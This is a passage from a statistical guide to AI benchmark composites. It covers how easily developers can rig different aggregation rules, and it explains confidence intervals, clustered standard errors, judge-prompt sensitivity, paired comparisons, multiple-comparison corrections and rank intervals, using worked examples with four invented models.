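A developer can easily rig the arithmetic mean on MMLU by concentrating on the subjects where the model has most to gain, since a perfect score on a weak subject raises the total a great deal. Under the mean win rate, first place on a subject counts the same however large the lead, so the developer has to win on nearly every subject.

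The medians describe typical models, most of which are far from first place. A strong model that could get there by training on only a few test sets is a more realistic threat. On MMLU, 14% of the models could reach first place under the arithmetic mean by training on five subjects or fewer, against 5% under the mean win rate. These shares are uncertain because they come from only 22 models by a handful of developers. On BIG-Bench Hard, the shares were 0.98% under the arithmetic mean, 0.49% under the mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority, which did best. The calculation favours models that cheat, because it assumes that training on a test set gives a perfect score on that set and doesn't lower scores on the others.

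The mean win rate is the hardest of the four rules to rig in the typical case, but adding another model can reverse the order of two existing ones. The arithmetic mean with fixed anchors prevents such reversals but is easier to rig. For a composite with few components, the risk of rigging is greater than these figures suggest. In the four-model example, any of B, C and D could take first place under the plain average if its developer trained it on a single test. If D learned to resist all 200 of the injected instructions in the test, its average would rise from 79 to 89, and it would also clear the floor of 65 on every component. Test items that no developer has seen would protect against this better than a change of formula.

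## Confidence intervals for components and for the total

Model A's total of 84.0 depends partly on which items the evaluator happened to test. A different set of 400 harmful requests or 500 tasks would probably have given slightly different percentages. A confidence interval shows how large such differences tend to be. Much of the current practice for language models goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), an Anthropic paper that applied standard methods from survey research and the social sciences to model testing.

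### What the interval refers to

Miller treats the items in a test as a random draw from a large, unseen population of similar items. The confidence interval is therefore for the model's score on that whole population. For the injected instructions, the population is all the instructions that the same people might have written by the same method. It doesn't include every attack the model will face in use.

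Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, show that a model's failure rate on translated prompts can be far above the interval calculated from the English originals. They translated 200 harmful English prompts into 60 languages. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct gave no unsafe answers to the English prompts, which would normally suggest a failure rate below about 1.5%, but its failure rate on the translated prompts averaged 13.7%.

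Sometimes an evaluator only wants to know the score on the published items. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures* (2026) gives the example of auditing a fixed bank of questions. A repeat of the test would use the same questions, so their varying difficulty is not a source of chance error. The only source is that the model may answer the same question differently next time, so a model that always gave the same answers would have no chance error. NIST, the American standards institute, calls the score on the fixed items "benchmark accuracy" and the score on the wider population "generalized accuracy", and plots the two separately. A buyer usually needs generalized accuracy, because users' requests will differ from the evaluator's 250 sensitive requests.

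The 95% describes the method used to calculate the interval. If the evaluator repeated the whole test many times with fresh items and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the population score.

### From one proportion to the total

Score each item 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and let p be the share of the population that the model would pass. The variance is the average squared distance from p. For one item it is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent items add, so the number of passes in n items has variance np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n to get a share divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of the result:

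SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For A's 70% on the 250 sensitive requests, this gives a standard error of √(0.70 × 0.30 / 250) = 0.029, or 2.9 points. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre, so the interval is 70 ± 5.7, or 64% to 76%, which is why it was uncertain whether A was above the 65% floor.

The formula holds only for items that a model passes or fails. If graders give marks from 1 to 5, the standard error is the standard deviation of the marks divided by √n. Miller found that Meta's Llama 3 report also used the pass/fail formula for fractional scores, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

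To get from the components to the total, multiply each standard error by the component's weight, square the results, add them and take the square root:

SE of total = √(w₁²SE₁² + … + wₖ²SEₖ²)

This works when each component has its own items, so that their sampling errors are independent. A's four standard errors are 0.98, 2.12, 2.90 and 1.79 points. Their squares add up to 17.06, and with weights of 1/4 the standard error of the total is √17.06 / 4 = 1.03 points.

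| Model | Total | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.0 | 1.03 | 82.0 to 86.0 |
| B | 83.5 | 1.07 | 81.4 to 85.6 |
| C | 82.5 | 0.99 | 80.6 to 84.4 |
| D | 79.0 | 1.14 | 76.8 to 81.2 |

The overlap between the confidence intervals for A and B doesn't settle which model is better, because both answered the same items and a paired comparison of their scores on each item could still show a difference.

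The evaluator can also use the calculation to decide where to spend money on more items. The sensitive requests contribute 8.40 of A's 17.06, almost half. Testing 250 more sensitive requests would cut the standard error of the total to 0.90, while testing 250 more tasks would cut it only to 1.00.

Normalisation changes the standard errors too. If the evaluator sets the floor for task completion at 60, as in the earlier example of the simple script, each point on that test becomes 2.5 points on the new scale. The standard error of A's task score grows from 1.79 to 4.47, and the standard error of its total from 1.03 to 1.45.

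For a non-linear rule, the drop in the total score when a pillar loses one point replaces that pillar's weight. Under the distance rule, A's total drops by about 0.20 for a lost point of safety and 0.68 for a lost point of usefulness. The standard errors of A's pillars are 1.17 and 1.70, so its distance score of 81.6 has a standard error of about √((0.20 × 1.17)² + (0.68 × 1.70)²) = 1.18.

### Items in families

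The formulas assume that test items are independent, but they often aren't. An author may write one injected instruction and produce ten versions by changing the names and the file type. A model that resists one version will probably resist the others, so the evaluator learns less from ten versions than from ten unrelated instructions.

If each family has m items, and the results of two items from the same family have correlation ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). The standard error is unchanged when ρ = 0, and each family counts as a single item when ρ = 1. Suppose A's 200 injected instructions came from 20 templates with ten versions each, and ρ was 0.3. The factor would be √3.7 = 1.92, the 200 items would give about as much precision as 54 independent ones, and the interval for A's total would widen to 81.4–86.6.

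An evaluator who has the results doesn't need to guess ρ. The clustered standard error that Miller recommends uses each item's deviation from the overall average:

1. Add up the deviations within each family.
2. Square each family's sum.
3. Add the squares, divide by n² and take the square root.

Deviations within a family are added together before squaring, so the error grows if they mostly have the same sign, and they largely cancel if their signs are mixed. Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals*, a summary of Miller's paper, recommends defining families by the unit of randomization, which is whatever the evaluator drew at random, such as a passage of text.

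The effect varies widely between tests. Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but only from 0.46 to 0.51 on RACE-H, another reading test.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew many samples of 100 maths problems from a large pool and measured how much the scores varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. With ten templates, the usual 95% interval was no wider than with 100, and it contained the pool's true score only 51% of the time. For these problems, ρ was about 0.74. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, tasks from the same repository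 had much less in common, with a typical ρ of about 0.03. Drawing 40 tasks from only two repositories raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

In a simulation in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025), intervals that ignored the families fell short of 95% coverage even with 10,000 items. Safety tests are especially prone to this problem because their authors often make many variants of a few harmful prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues made up to 15 harmful variants of each of their 200 prompts in each language, or up to 180,000 in all. For a model that fails 10% of them, the standard error is 0.07 points if all the variants are independent and 2.1 points if all the variants of one original succeed or fail together. The true standard error lies somewhere between, and a reader can't work out where from the number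 of prompts alone.

### Repeated answers and shared prompts

An evaluator who sends each of the 250 sensitive requests five times has 1,250 answers but only 250 requests. The evaluator should average the five answers to each request and calculate the standard error from the 250 averages. Miller considers a case in which the model's chance of passing an item is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In that case, asking each item K times multiplies the variance by (1 + 2/K) / 3. Five answers reduce the standard error to 68% of its size with one answer, but an evaluator who pooled all 1,250 answers as if they were independent would report 45%. Unlimited repeats would not reduce the standard error below 58%, because the choice of requests still varies. Adding new requests is therefore better than repeating old ones if a new request costs no more than a repeat.

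Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, to get stable results with less computation. Doing so can turn variation between answers into variation between items, which repeats don't reduce. The evaluator would also no longer be testing the model as people use it.

The formula for the total does not hold when components share prompts. Suppose half of the 500 tasks were follow-ups to the sensitive requests, so that a run of hard topics would lower both usefulness results. For each such pair of components, the variance of the total gains the term 2 × w₁ × w₂ × r × SE₁ × SE₂, where r is the correlation between their chance errors. With r = 0.3, the standard error of A's total rises from 1.03 to 1.12.

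The correlation can also be negative. Neuwinger and colleagues built harmless twins of their harmful prompts by changing only the dangerous words. A model that refuses because of the remaining wording does well on the harmful twin and badly on the harmless one. The errors then partly offset each other in an average, so the simple formula makes the interval slightly too wide.

### Rates near zero

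If a model mishandles none of 100 harmful requests, the formula gives a standard error of √(1 × 0 / 100) = 0, as though the result were certain. But a model with a true failure rate of 3% would have no failures in 100 independent requests about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048). When there are no failures in n requests, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 requests and 0.75% for the apology program on the 400 harmful requests.

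The chief correction to Miller's advice concerns small tests and extreme results. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to relying on the central limit theorem (CLT), the result that averages of many independent items follow a roughly normal distribution. They simulated 80,000 test results with known true scores, using 3, 10, 30 or 100 items. Even with 100 items, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items they did worse. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, came much closer. With z = 1.96, it is:

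(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The extra terms pull the interval's centre towards 50% and keep its width above zero when the score is 0% or 100%. Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior, which treats every true score as equally likely beforehand, performed about as well. For items in families, only a Bayesian model that included the families had the right coverage at every sample size, so the clustered standard error that Miller recommends fell short at some sizes.

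This correction matters little for the four totals, since each combines 1,350 items, but it does affect C's 99% on harmful requests. The usual formula puts C's failure rate between 0.03% and 2.0%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.4% to 2.5%. A firm concerned with how bad C might be should plan for a failure rate of 2.5%.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap draws new samples from the tested items, treating them as a stand-in for the population, instead of relying on formulas. For a composite with families, it works as follows.

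1. Sort the items of each component into families. A prompt with several answers is a family too, and an item with no relatives is a family of one.
2. From a component with G families, draw G families at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all. Take all the items and answers in each family drawn.
3. Recalculate the component's percentage from the drawn items, and do the same for every component. If a family has items in two components, draw it once and use its results in both.
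4. Normalise, weight and combine the new percentages exactly as in the published score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 10,000 times and record the total each time.
6. Sort the totals. The values below which 2.5% and 97.5% of them fall are the ends of the 95% interval.

Drawing single items instead of whole families in step 2 would bring back the assumption that items are independent. Step 4 matters when the normalisation depends on other models. With min-max scaling, a lucky draw for D can change A's score, so the evaluator has to draw the same families for all four models and rescale them together.

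Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, where the formula gives the same answer with less work. He makes an exception for complicated scores, and many composites are complicated in his sense.

Bootstrapping can't make up for a sample with too few independent groups. Qiu found that intervals from resampling whole templates covered the true score 85% of the time with ten maths templates. For programming tasks, coverage was 53% with two repositories. It was 0% with one, because every resample contained only that repository. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem in data with about 30 texts per person. Coverage was below 90% with fewer than 20 people, and an interval based on the effective number of independent texts did better.

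To correct this, Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results on similar items and widens the ordinary interval by the family factor. This restored coverage to 93–98% for the maths problems and 94–95% for the programming tasks. It worked less well when the score was whether any of 16 attempts succeeded, with coverage of 76% for ten templates. Evaluators who let an attacker try 16 times and count any success should be careful with this method, because their score has the same form.

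### Errors that more items do not remove

Adding test items reduces chance error. Four times as many items in every component would halve A's standard error to 0.52. But if the grader is too lenient, or the instructions confuse one model more than another, adding items does not remove the bias, and the interval narrows around the wrong value.

Model judges, the language models that grade other models' answers, are one source of such errors. The *Alignment Leaderboard*, which tests 37 behaviours, had three model judges score about 450 conversations from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.5 gave an average score of 4.06 and GPT-5.2 gave 3.43, though their scores correlated at 0.77. A difference in strictness that affects all models equally doesn't change their order, but it can change whether a model meets a fixed minimum score.

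Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, kept the judge the same and changed only its instructions. Six models answered the 400 requests of HarmBench, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded every answer under 12 differently worded prompts, all with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a spread of 24.2 points, while the sampling interval for a rate of 25% on 400 items is only about 8 points wide. GPT-4.1's rate moved by 2 points. Most of the variation came from surface wording. Switching between prompts of the same type, which differed only in phrases such as "senior AI safety evaluator" and "seasoned content safety specialist", moved a rate by up to 20.1 points.

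The models' order varied much less across prompts than their rates did. Kendall's tau between the rankings averaged 0.89, with a 95% interval of 0.80 to 0.96, so two prompts typically ordered fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models differently. DeepSeek V3 ranked least safe under every prompt, and most reversals were among the middle models. In 83.6% of bootstrap samples, at least two prompts put GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in opposite orders. This figure overstates the instability, because a sample counts even if only one of the 12 prompts differs from the rest. In the actual results, Sonnet had the lower harmful rate under nine prompts and GLM-5 under two, and they tied under one.

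The type of harm mattered even more. The swing was 39.6 points on the 100 copyright items, zero on harassment, and no more than 5.4 points on any other category. Copyright makes up a quarter of the test, so this could move the overall rate by about 10 points. The overall rate, averaged over the six models, ranged from 5.7% to 17.6%, a swing of about 12 points. Unclear copyright rules therefore probably account for most of the instability, and an evaluator could remove much of it by reporting copyright separately.

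Zhang's study had no human labels, so it can't show which prompt is right. Its intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of requests, because each model answered once. Some swings in the preprint's appendix differ from those in the main results (6.4 points instead of 18.6 for GLM-5), but the main results match the published rates for each prompt.

### Settings outside the judge

An evaluator makes other choices before grading starts. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested three small open models, Qwen-2.5, Mistral and Yi-1.5, on five benchmarks. It varied the prompt template, the randomness of the answers, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the scoring method. This produced 612 cells, each a combination of model, benchmark and settings.

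On every benchmark, changing the settings could reverse the order of at least two models. On XSTest, which tests over-refusal, all six orders of the three models appeared among 48 combinations of settings. Five of the six still appeared when the less standard settings were excluded. On TruthfulQA, 47.9% of the combinations put one pair of models in the opposite order from the majority.

Some of this disagreement comes from a change in what the test measures. Some cells graded the text that a model wrote, and others graded which of several fixed answers it gave the highest probability. Among the TruthfulQA cells that used fixed answers, all 12 combinations gave the same order. Among those that used written text, up to 36.1% still disagreed with the majority. The count also treats a reversal of a tenth of a point the same as one of ten points, and models of similar quality will change places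 easily. The researchers limit their claims to these three models, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters and ran in a compressed form. The study shows that an evaluator who favours one model could often find ordinary settings that suit it, but not how often the leading commercial models would change places.

The researchers also ran Qwen-2.5 through three popular testing packages with nominally the same settings. Its scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ, a test of social bias, because the packages score answers differently. A score is therefore hard to reproduce without the name and version of the package.

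### Reporting both kinds of variation

It is better to report sampling uncertainty and variation across settings separately than to combine them into one wide interval. Li, Fan and Zhuang do this, and use "sensitivity intervals" for the latter. A sampling interval assumes that items were drawn at random, but evaluators usually pick judge prompts by hand, so there is no basis for claiming that 95% of all reasonable prompts would give scores in the range. More items narrow the sampling interval, while a clearer definition of harm may narrow the range across judges.

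Suppose the evaluator regrades A's answers to the harmful requests with five judge prompts and gets results from 92% to 98%. Rewording the instructions for the 500 tasks in four ways gives results from 74% to 84%. These invented figures could appear beside A's total of 84.0 as follows.

| What varied | Kind of range | A's total |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | 95% confidence interval | 82.0 to 86.0 |
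| Judge prompt (5 wordings) | lowest to highest | 83.0 to 84.5 |
| Task instructions (4 wordings) | lowest to highest | 82.5 to 85.0 |

The middle column matters because most published error bars have no clear label, according to the blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. A bar of one standard error on each side covers the true value only about 68% of the time, so a reader who takes it for a 95% interval will be overconfident.

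Changing one setting at a time can miss combinations that matter. In *SafetyRepro*, between 41% and 54% of the variation came from interactions, such as a template that helped one model and hurt another. An evaluator who can't test every combination can test a random selection. If the settings are a random sample from a defined set, the evaluator can defend a single interval that includes the variation they cause. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) describes models that divide the variation among its sources, and the evaluator should publish those shares next to the combined interval.

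The evaluator should also publish each model's score under every setting, because ranges alone don't show whether the models' scores rise and fall together. In Zhang's results, Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful rate ran from 4.8% to 21.9%. That range overlaps DeepSeek V3's by more than 8 percentage points, yet Sonnet had the lower rate under all 12 prompts.

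## Why a small gap in rank may mean nothing

Model A ranks first with a total of 84.0, half a point above model B's 83.5. Even if A's true lead were half a point, B would score higher on about one in three new sets of items of the same size. To judge a lead like this, the evaluator needs the standard error of the difference between the two totals, which differs from the standard error of either total.

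### The difference between two models

The simplest calculation treats A and B as if they had answered separate samples of items. Their chance errors are then independent, so their variances add, and the standard error of the difference is √(1.03² + 1.07²) = 1.49 points. The 95% confidence interval is 0.5 ± 2.9, which runs from 2.4 points in B's favor to 3.4 points in A's.

In fact both models answered the same 1,350 items, and a paired comparison makes use of this. The evaluator subtracts B's result from A's on each item and calculates the standard error from those differences. For one component, this is equivalent to:

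SE of difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' results across the items. Anthropic's summary of Miller's paper reports values between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular tests. If r is 0.5 on all four components, the standard error of the difference between the totals falls to 1.07 and the interval narrows to between −1.6 and 2.6.

The 250 sensitive requests show where the gain comes from. A answered 175 of them and B answered 215. With a correlation of about 0.5, the results would divide like this:

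| | B answered | B did not answer |
|---|---|---|
| A answered | 170 | 5 |
| A did not answer | 45 | 30 |

The 16-point gap comes entirely from the 50 requests on which the models disagree, since the difference is zero on each of the other 200. If the evaluator had drawn more of the hard requests that neither model answers, both scores would have dropped but the gap would hardly have changed. The gap's standard error is 2.6 points with pairing and 3.6 without.

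If two models tend to fail on different items, r is negative and pairing widens the interval. The paired interval is still the right one to report, because both models answered the same items.

Pairing isn't enough to separate A from B. If the measured gap stayed at half a point, the evaluator would need about 18 times as many items, or some 24,000, for the paired interval just to exclude zero. Without pairing, the evaluator would need 34 times as many. Even with 24,000 items and pairing, the evaluator would miss a true half-point lead about half the time, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the lead, the evaluator would need about 36 times the original number of items.

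Failing to find a difference does not prove that two models are equal. The paired interval for A and B includes zero, but it also includes a 2-point lead for A and a 1-point lead for B. With a small enough test, almost any two models would show no significant difference. To claim that two models are equally good, an evaluator has to say how large a difference still counts as equal, then show that the whole interval lies inside that range. These results support the claim that A and B differ by less than 3 points, but not that they differ by less than 2.

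### Comparing intervals by eye

Overlapping error bars don't show that two models are tied, though many readers compare models this way. C's interval runs from 80.6 to 84.4 and D's from 76.8 to 81.2, so the two overlap. C still leads by 3.5 points, and even without pairing, the 95% interval for that difference is 0.55 to 6.45, which excludes zero.

Requiring two models' confidence intervals to be separate before calling their scores different is too strict, because it adds the two margins of error together. The 95% intervals for models C and D separate only when the gap in their scores exceeds 1.96 × (0.99 + 1.14) = 4.2 points. Independent errors partly cancel, so a gap of 1.96 × √(0.99² + 1.14²) = 3.0 points is enough for significance at the 5% level. When two models have equal standard errors, requiring separate intervals amounts to testing at a level of about 0.6% instead of 5%.

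*League tables and their limitations* (Goldstein and Spiegelhalter, 1996) examined comparisons of schools and health services and warned that ranks are particularly sensitive to chance. For schools, it used intervals that readers can compare by eye, because two schools differ significantly only if their intervals don't overlap. When the standard errors are similar, such an interval extends about 1.39 standard errors on each side. C's would run from 81.1 to 83.9 and D's from 77.4 to 80.6, so a reader would correctly see a gap. The chart needs a clear label, though, because each of these intervals covers the model's true score only about 83% of the time.

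Goldstein and Spiegelhalter recommend these intervals for comparing a particular pair, such as two local schools that parents are choosing between. Someone who reads a whole ranking makes many comparisons, so the intervals need a further correction.

### Many comparisons at once

Four models make six pairs. If all four were equally good and the evaluator tested every pair at the 5% significance level, the chance of finding at least one false difference would be about 20%. Twenty-five equally good models would make 300 pairs, and the evaluator would find 15 false differences on average.

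Holm's correction (1979) keeps the chance of reporting even one false difference at or below 5%. It starts from each comparison's p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equal.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, here 0.05/6.
3. If it is no larger than that limit, count the difference as resolved and compare the next p-value with 0.05/5, the one after with 0.05/4, and so on.
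4. Stop at the first p-value above its limit. That comparison and all the remaining ones are unresolved.

The table applies the correction to the six differences, treating the models' samples as independent.

| Comparison | Difference | p-value | Holm's limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over D | 5.0 | 0.0011 | 0.0083 | resolved |
| B over D | 4.5 | 0.0039 | 0.0100 | resolved |
| C over D | 3.5 | 0.0200 | 0.0125 | unresolved |
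| A over C | 1.5 | 0.29 | – | unresolved |
| B over C | 1.0 | 0.49 | – | unresolved |
| A over B | 0.5 | 0.74 | – | unresolved |

The interval for C's lead over D excludes zero when that pair is tested alone, but includes zero after the correction for testing all six gaps. A buyer who had narrowed the choice to C and D before the test can use the uncorrected interval, but the corrected one applies if the buyer picked out this gap after looking at all six.

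Pairing could also make the difference between C and D statistically significant. If the chance errors in their totals had a correlation of only 0.15, the p-value would fall to 0.012, just under Holm's limit.

### From comparisons to ranks

A rank interval is the range of ranks that the evidence leaves open for a model. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the counting rule. With M models and rank 1 as the best:

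- best possible rank = 1 + the number of models shown to be better
- worst possible rank = M − the number of models shown to be worse

| Model | Shown to be better | Shown to be worse | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | D | 1 to 3 |
| B | none | D | 1 to 3 |
| C | none | none | 1 to 4 |
| D | A and B | none | 3 to 4 |

The evidence shows only that A and B are better than D. Eight of the 24 possible rankings of the four models are consistent with this, including the published one.

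*Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighbourhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2024) gives general methods for such intervals and distinguishes marginal from simultaneous ones. A marginal interval has a 95% chance of covering one particular model's true rank. Simultaneous intervals have a 95% chance of covering all the models' true ranks at once, so they are usually wider. The intervals in the table are simultaneous.

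Someone who cares only about D can correct for D's three comparisons instead of all six. All three then remain significant, and D's marginal interval is rank 4 alone. C's marginal interval is still 1 to 4, because even its strongest comparison, its lead over D, has a p-value of 0.0200, above the first limit of 0.05/3 = 0.0167. A reader who compared the two intervals would conclude that D is definitely last and C is possibly last. Each interval is valid for its own model, but the guarantee doesn't cover both together.

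Rank intervals also tend to widen as the list gets longer. In the 2020 working paper of the same study, Mogstad and colleagues ranked American commuting zones by intergenerational mobility. The intervals were small for the 50 most populous zones, but the ranking became much less informative when they included every zone. Their conclusions about which developed countries do best and worst at reading, maths and science were fairly robust. Small samples add to the uncertainty. Marshall and Spiegelhalter, in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, warn that comparisons can unfairly penalise or credit clinics with few cases, and the same applies to a model tested on few items.

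Evaluators don't have to program the methods themselves. *csranks* (2024), a package for the statistical language R, calculates several kinds of rank interval.

### What counts as the sample

The width of a rank interval depends on what the evaluator treats as the sample. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) analysed 15 models' answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They took 100 questions from each subject, each asked in 100 different wordings, for a total of 570,000 answers per model. They ran paired tests with Holm's correction in three ways.

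| Unit of comparison | Number of units | Marginal rank intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 570,000 | one rank for each model |
| Subject | 57 | overlapping, with three models that could be fourth |
| Prompt wording | 100 | similar to those for single answers |

Each model's average score is the same in every row, and only the standard errors differ. Treating each answer as a separate unit produces a clear ranking, but that ranking applies only to these exact questions and wordings. A buyer whose work doesn't exactly match any of the 57 subjects should use the second row, which treats the subjects as a sample from a wider range.

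The models' relative strengths varied much more between subjects than between wordings, and in 27 of the subjects the test could barely separate the models. The smaller number of subjects does not explain the difference in how stable the rankings were, since the ranking stayed stable when Neuhof and Benjamini used only 57 of the wordings. Wording may have a larger effect in safety tests, given the reversals in *SafetyRepro*.

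The method used to calculate rank intervals also matters. An evaluator might bootstrap the ranks directly, ranking the models in each resample and taking the middle 95% of each model's ranks. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) shows in simulations that this method fails when some models are equally good. The bootstrap intervals covered the true ranks 98% of the time without ties but only 66% with them. Every resample comes from the same observed data, so a lead that arose by chance reappears in most resamples and looks real. Intervals based on paired tests and Holm's correction covered the true ranks 98% of the time even with ties.

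The same paper calculates rank intervals for 45 models on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, and its interval included only rank 1. OpenAI's o3 came second, with an interval of 2 to 7, and the model in 18th place could have been anywhere from 10th to 23rd. Gemini led o3 by 44 points on Arena's scale, while o3 led the model in seventh place by only 13. The models date from 2025, so these ranks are out of date.

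### Ranks on new tasks

Even a precise average rank may be a poor guide to a model's rank on the next task. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore also calculate prediction intervals for a new task. They find a model's rank interval on every existing task, then drop about the lowest quarter of the lower ends and the highest quarter of the upper ends. More test items per task narrow the separate rank intervals, but the prediction interval stays wide if the model's rank really changes from task to task.

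They tried this on TabArena, which compares 44 methods of making predictions from tables of data on 51 datasets. Two of the leading methods, CatBoost and RealMLP, had identical prediction intervals. On a dataset about airline passengers' satisfaction, however, RealMLP's rank interval was 1 wide and CatBoost's was 6. The prediction intervals have a guaranteed coverage of only 45%, rather than the usual 95%, because the researchers allow a 50% error in combining the tasks and 5% within each task. Coverage in their simulations was much higher.

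Avelar Menendez and colleagues make the rank depend on the type of request. They give each model a strength θ that changes with features of the prompt, and the probability that people prefer model j to model i is 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − θᵢ)). They build confidence intervals for the differences in strength and count the order of two models as resolved if the interval for their difference excludes zero.

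In a comparison of ten models based on about 140,000 Arena votes, the order depended heavily on the task. Grok-4 ranked 10th on a mix of features typical of complex coding (rank interval 10 to 10) and 1st on a mix typical of creative work (1 to 1). Qwen-Max ranked 2nd on the coding mix (1 to 3) and 9th on the creative mix (4 to 10). A single overall rank for either model would be a poor guide both for buyers who need complex coding and for those who need creative work.

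The separate results for ten categories of prompt call for caution because they give 100 marginal intervals, and the 95% guarantee applies to each interval alone. As many as five could be expected to miss the true rank. Searching the tables for the most decisive result therefore reintroduces the problem of multiple comparisons.

The researchers also studied prompt length, using five older models and simultaneous intervals. For prompts of fewer than 14 tokens (words or pieces of words), GPT-4-1106 was first and Vicuna-7b was fifth, each with a single possible rank. For prompts of more than 1,127 tokens, all five models had intervals of 1 to 5. The votes therefore don't determine the models' order on long prompts, though the models may still differ in quality. The estimates for very long prompts also depend on the method's assumption that a model's strength changes in a straight line with prompt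 length.

### Bands

A band is a group of models that the evaluator reports together because the evidence does not reliably rank them. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) uses bands for 25 models tested on conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the users' side of 718 simulated conversations and revised a list of criteria for each. A model's score is the weighted share of the criteria that its replies meet. Scores ranged from 0.412 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.884 for Muse Spark 1.2.

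The researchers compared each model with the next one down, using a paired bootstrap that drew the same conversations for both. Only 11 of the 24 gaps were significant, which divided the 25 models into 12 bands. The two largest bands have seven models each, with scores from 0.736 to 0.712 and from 0.697 to 0.669. A numbered list would have given the models in each of these bands seven different ranks.

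Rein and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports comparisons between bands but not within a band. Tests of neighbouring models don't show that comparisons within a band are unsupported, because the evidence may separate model X from model Z even if it can't separate X from Y or Y from Z.

This happens among the four invented models. Suppose the evaluator tests only neighbouring models (A against B, B against C and C against D) and applies Holm's correction to those three tests. The smallest p-value is 0.0200, for C over D, which is above the limit of 0.0167, so all four models fall into one band. Yet A leads D by 5.0 points, with an interval of 2.0 to 8.0, and that difference remained significant under the stricter correction for all six pairs.

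It may have happened in DistressBench too. The top and bottom models in the higher seven-model band are 0.024 apart. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers find a difference of 0.023 between two versions of Claude on 668 of the conversations, with an interval of 0.016 to 0.031. Results from two versions of one model are probably more correlated than results from unrelated models, so pairing would help less within the band. Still, the evidence might well separate the band's first model from its seventh.

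One solution is to let the groups overlap. With all six pairs tested, the four models form one group of A, B and C and another of C and D. The order of two models is resolved only if no group contains both, so readers can see that A and B are better than D and that C's position is open. If the bands must not overlap, the evaluator should draw a boundary only where tests show that every model above it is better than every model below it. No boundary in the example meets that condition, so the evaluator would have to publish a single band and add that A and B are better than D.

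### Whether the difference matters

With enough test items, an evaluator can detect almost any difference between models, including one too small to matter. The evaluator or buyer should therefore decide the smallest difference that would matter before seeing the results, preferably based on the consequences of choosing one model over another.

Suppose a clinic expects 50,000 sensitive requests a year. A nurse handles each request the model leaves unanswered, which costs the clinic $4, and switching to another model would cost $8,000 a year. Answering one percentage point more of the requests would save $2,000, since that is 500 requests, so a new model would have to answer at least 4 points more to cover the cost of switching. If the total score has four equally weighted components and the other three are the same for both models, those 4 points add 1 point to the total.

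The next table applies a 1-point limit to four results. The intervals are for single comparisons planned in advance, so a buyer who compares every pair would need wider ones.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over D | 5.0 | 2.0 to 8.0 | better by enough to matter |
| C over D | 3.5 | 0.55 to 6.45 | better, but perhaps not by enough |
| A over B, paired | 0.5 | −1.6 to 2.6 | undetermined |
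| A over B, paired, with 18 times the items | 0.5 | 0.01 to 0.99 | better, but not by enough |

In the last row, the evaluator has used about 24,000 items to establish a lead that the clinic has no reason to act on. As with a floor, the evaluator has to set the limit before seeing the results. An evaluator with no practical basis for a limit can derive one from the data, but Neuhof and Benjamini advise using one part of the data to choose it and another part to run the tests. When they required a lead of more than 2 percentage points on MMLU, even the analysis of 570,000 answers no longer gave each model its own rank.

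The clinic would do better to apply its 4-point limit directly to the sensitive requests. B leads A by 16 points on these, with a paired interval of 10.8 to 21.2, so even the low end is well above the limit. A's 8-point lead on each of the two safety tests offsets this in the totals, which is why A and B rank almost level even though they would behave very differently in use.

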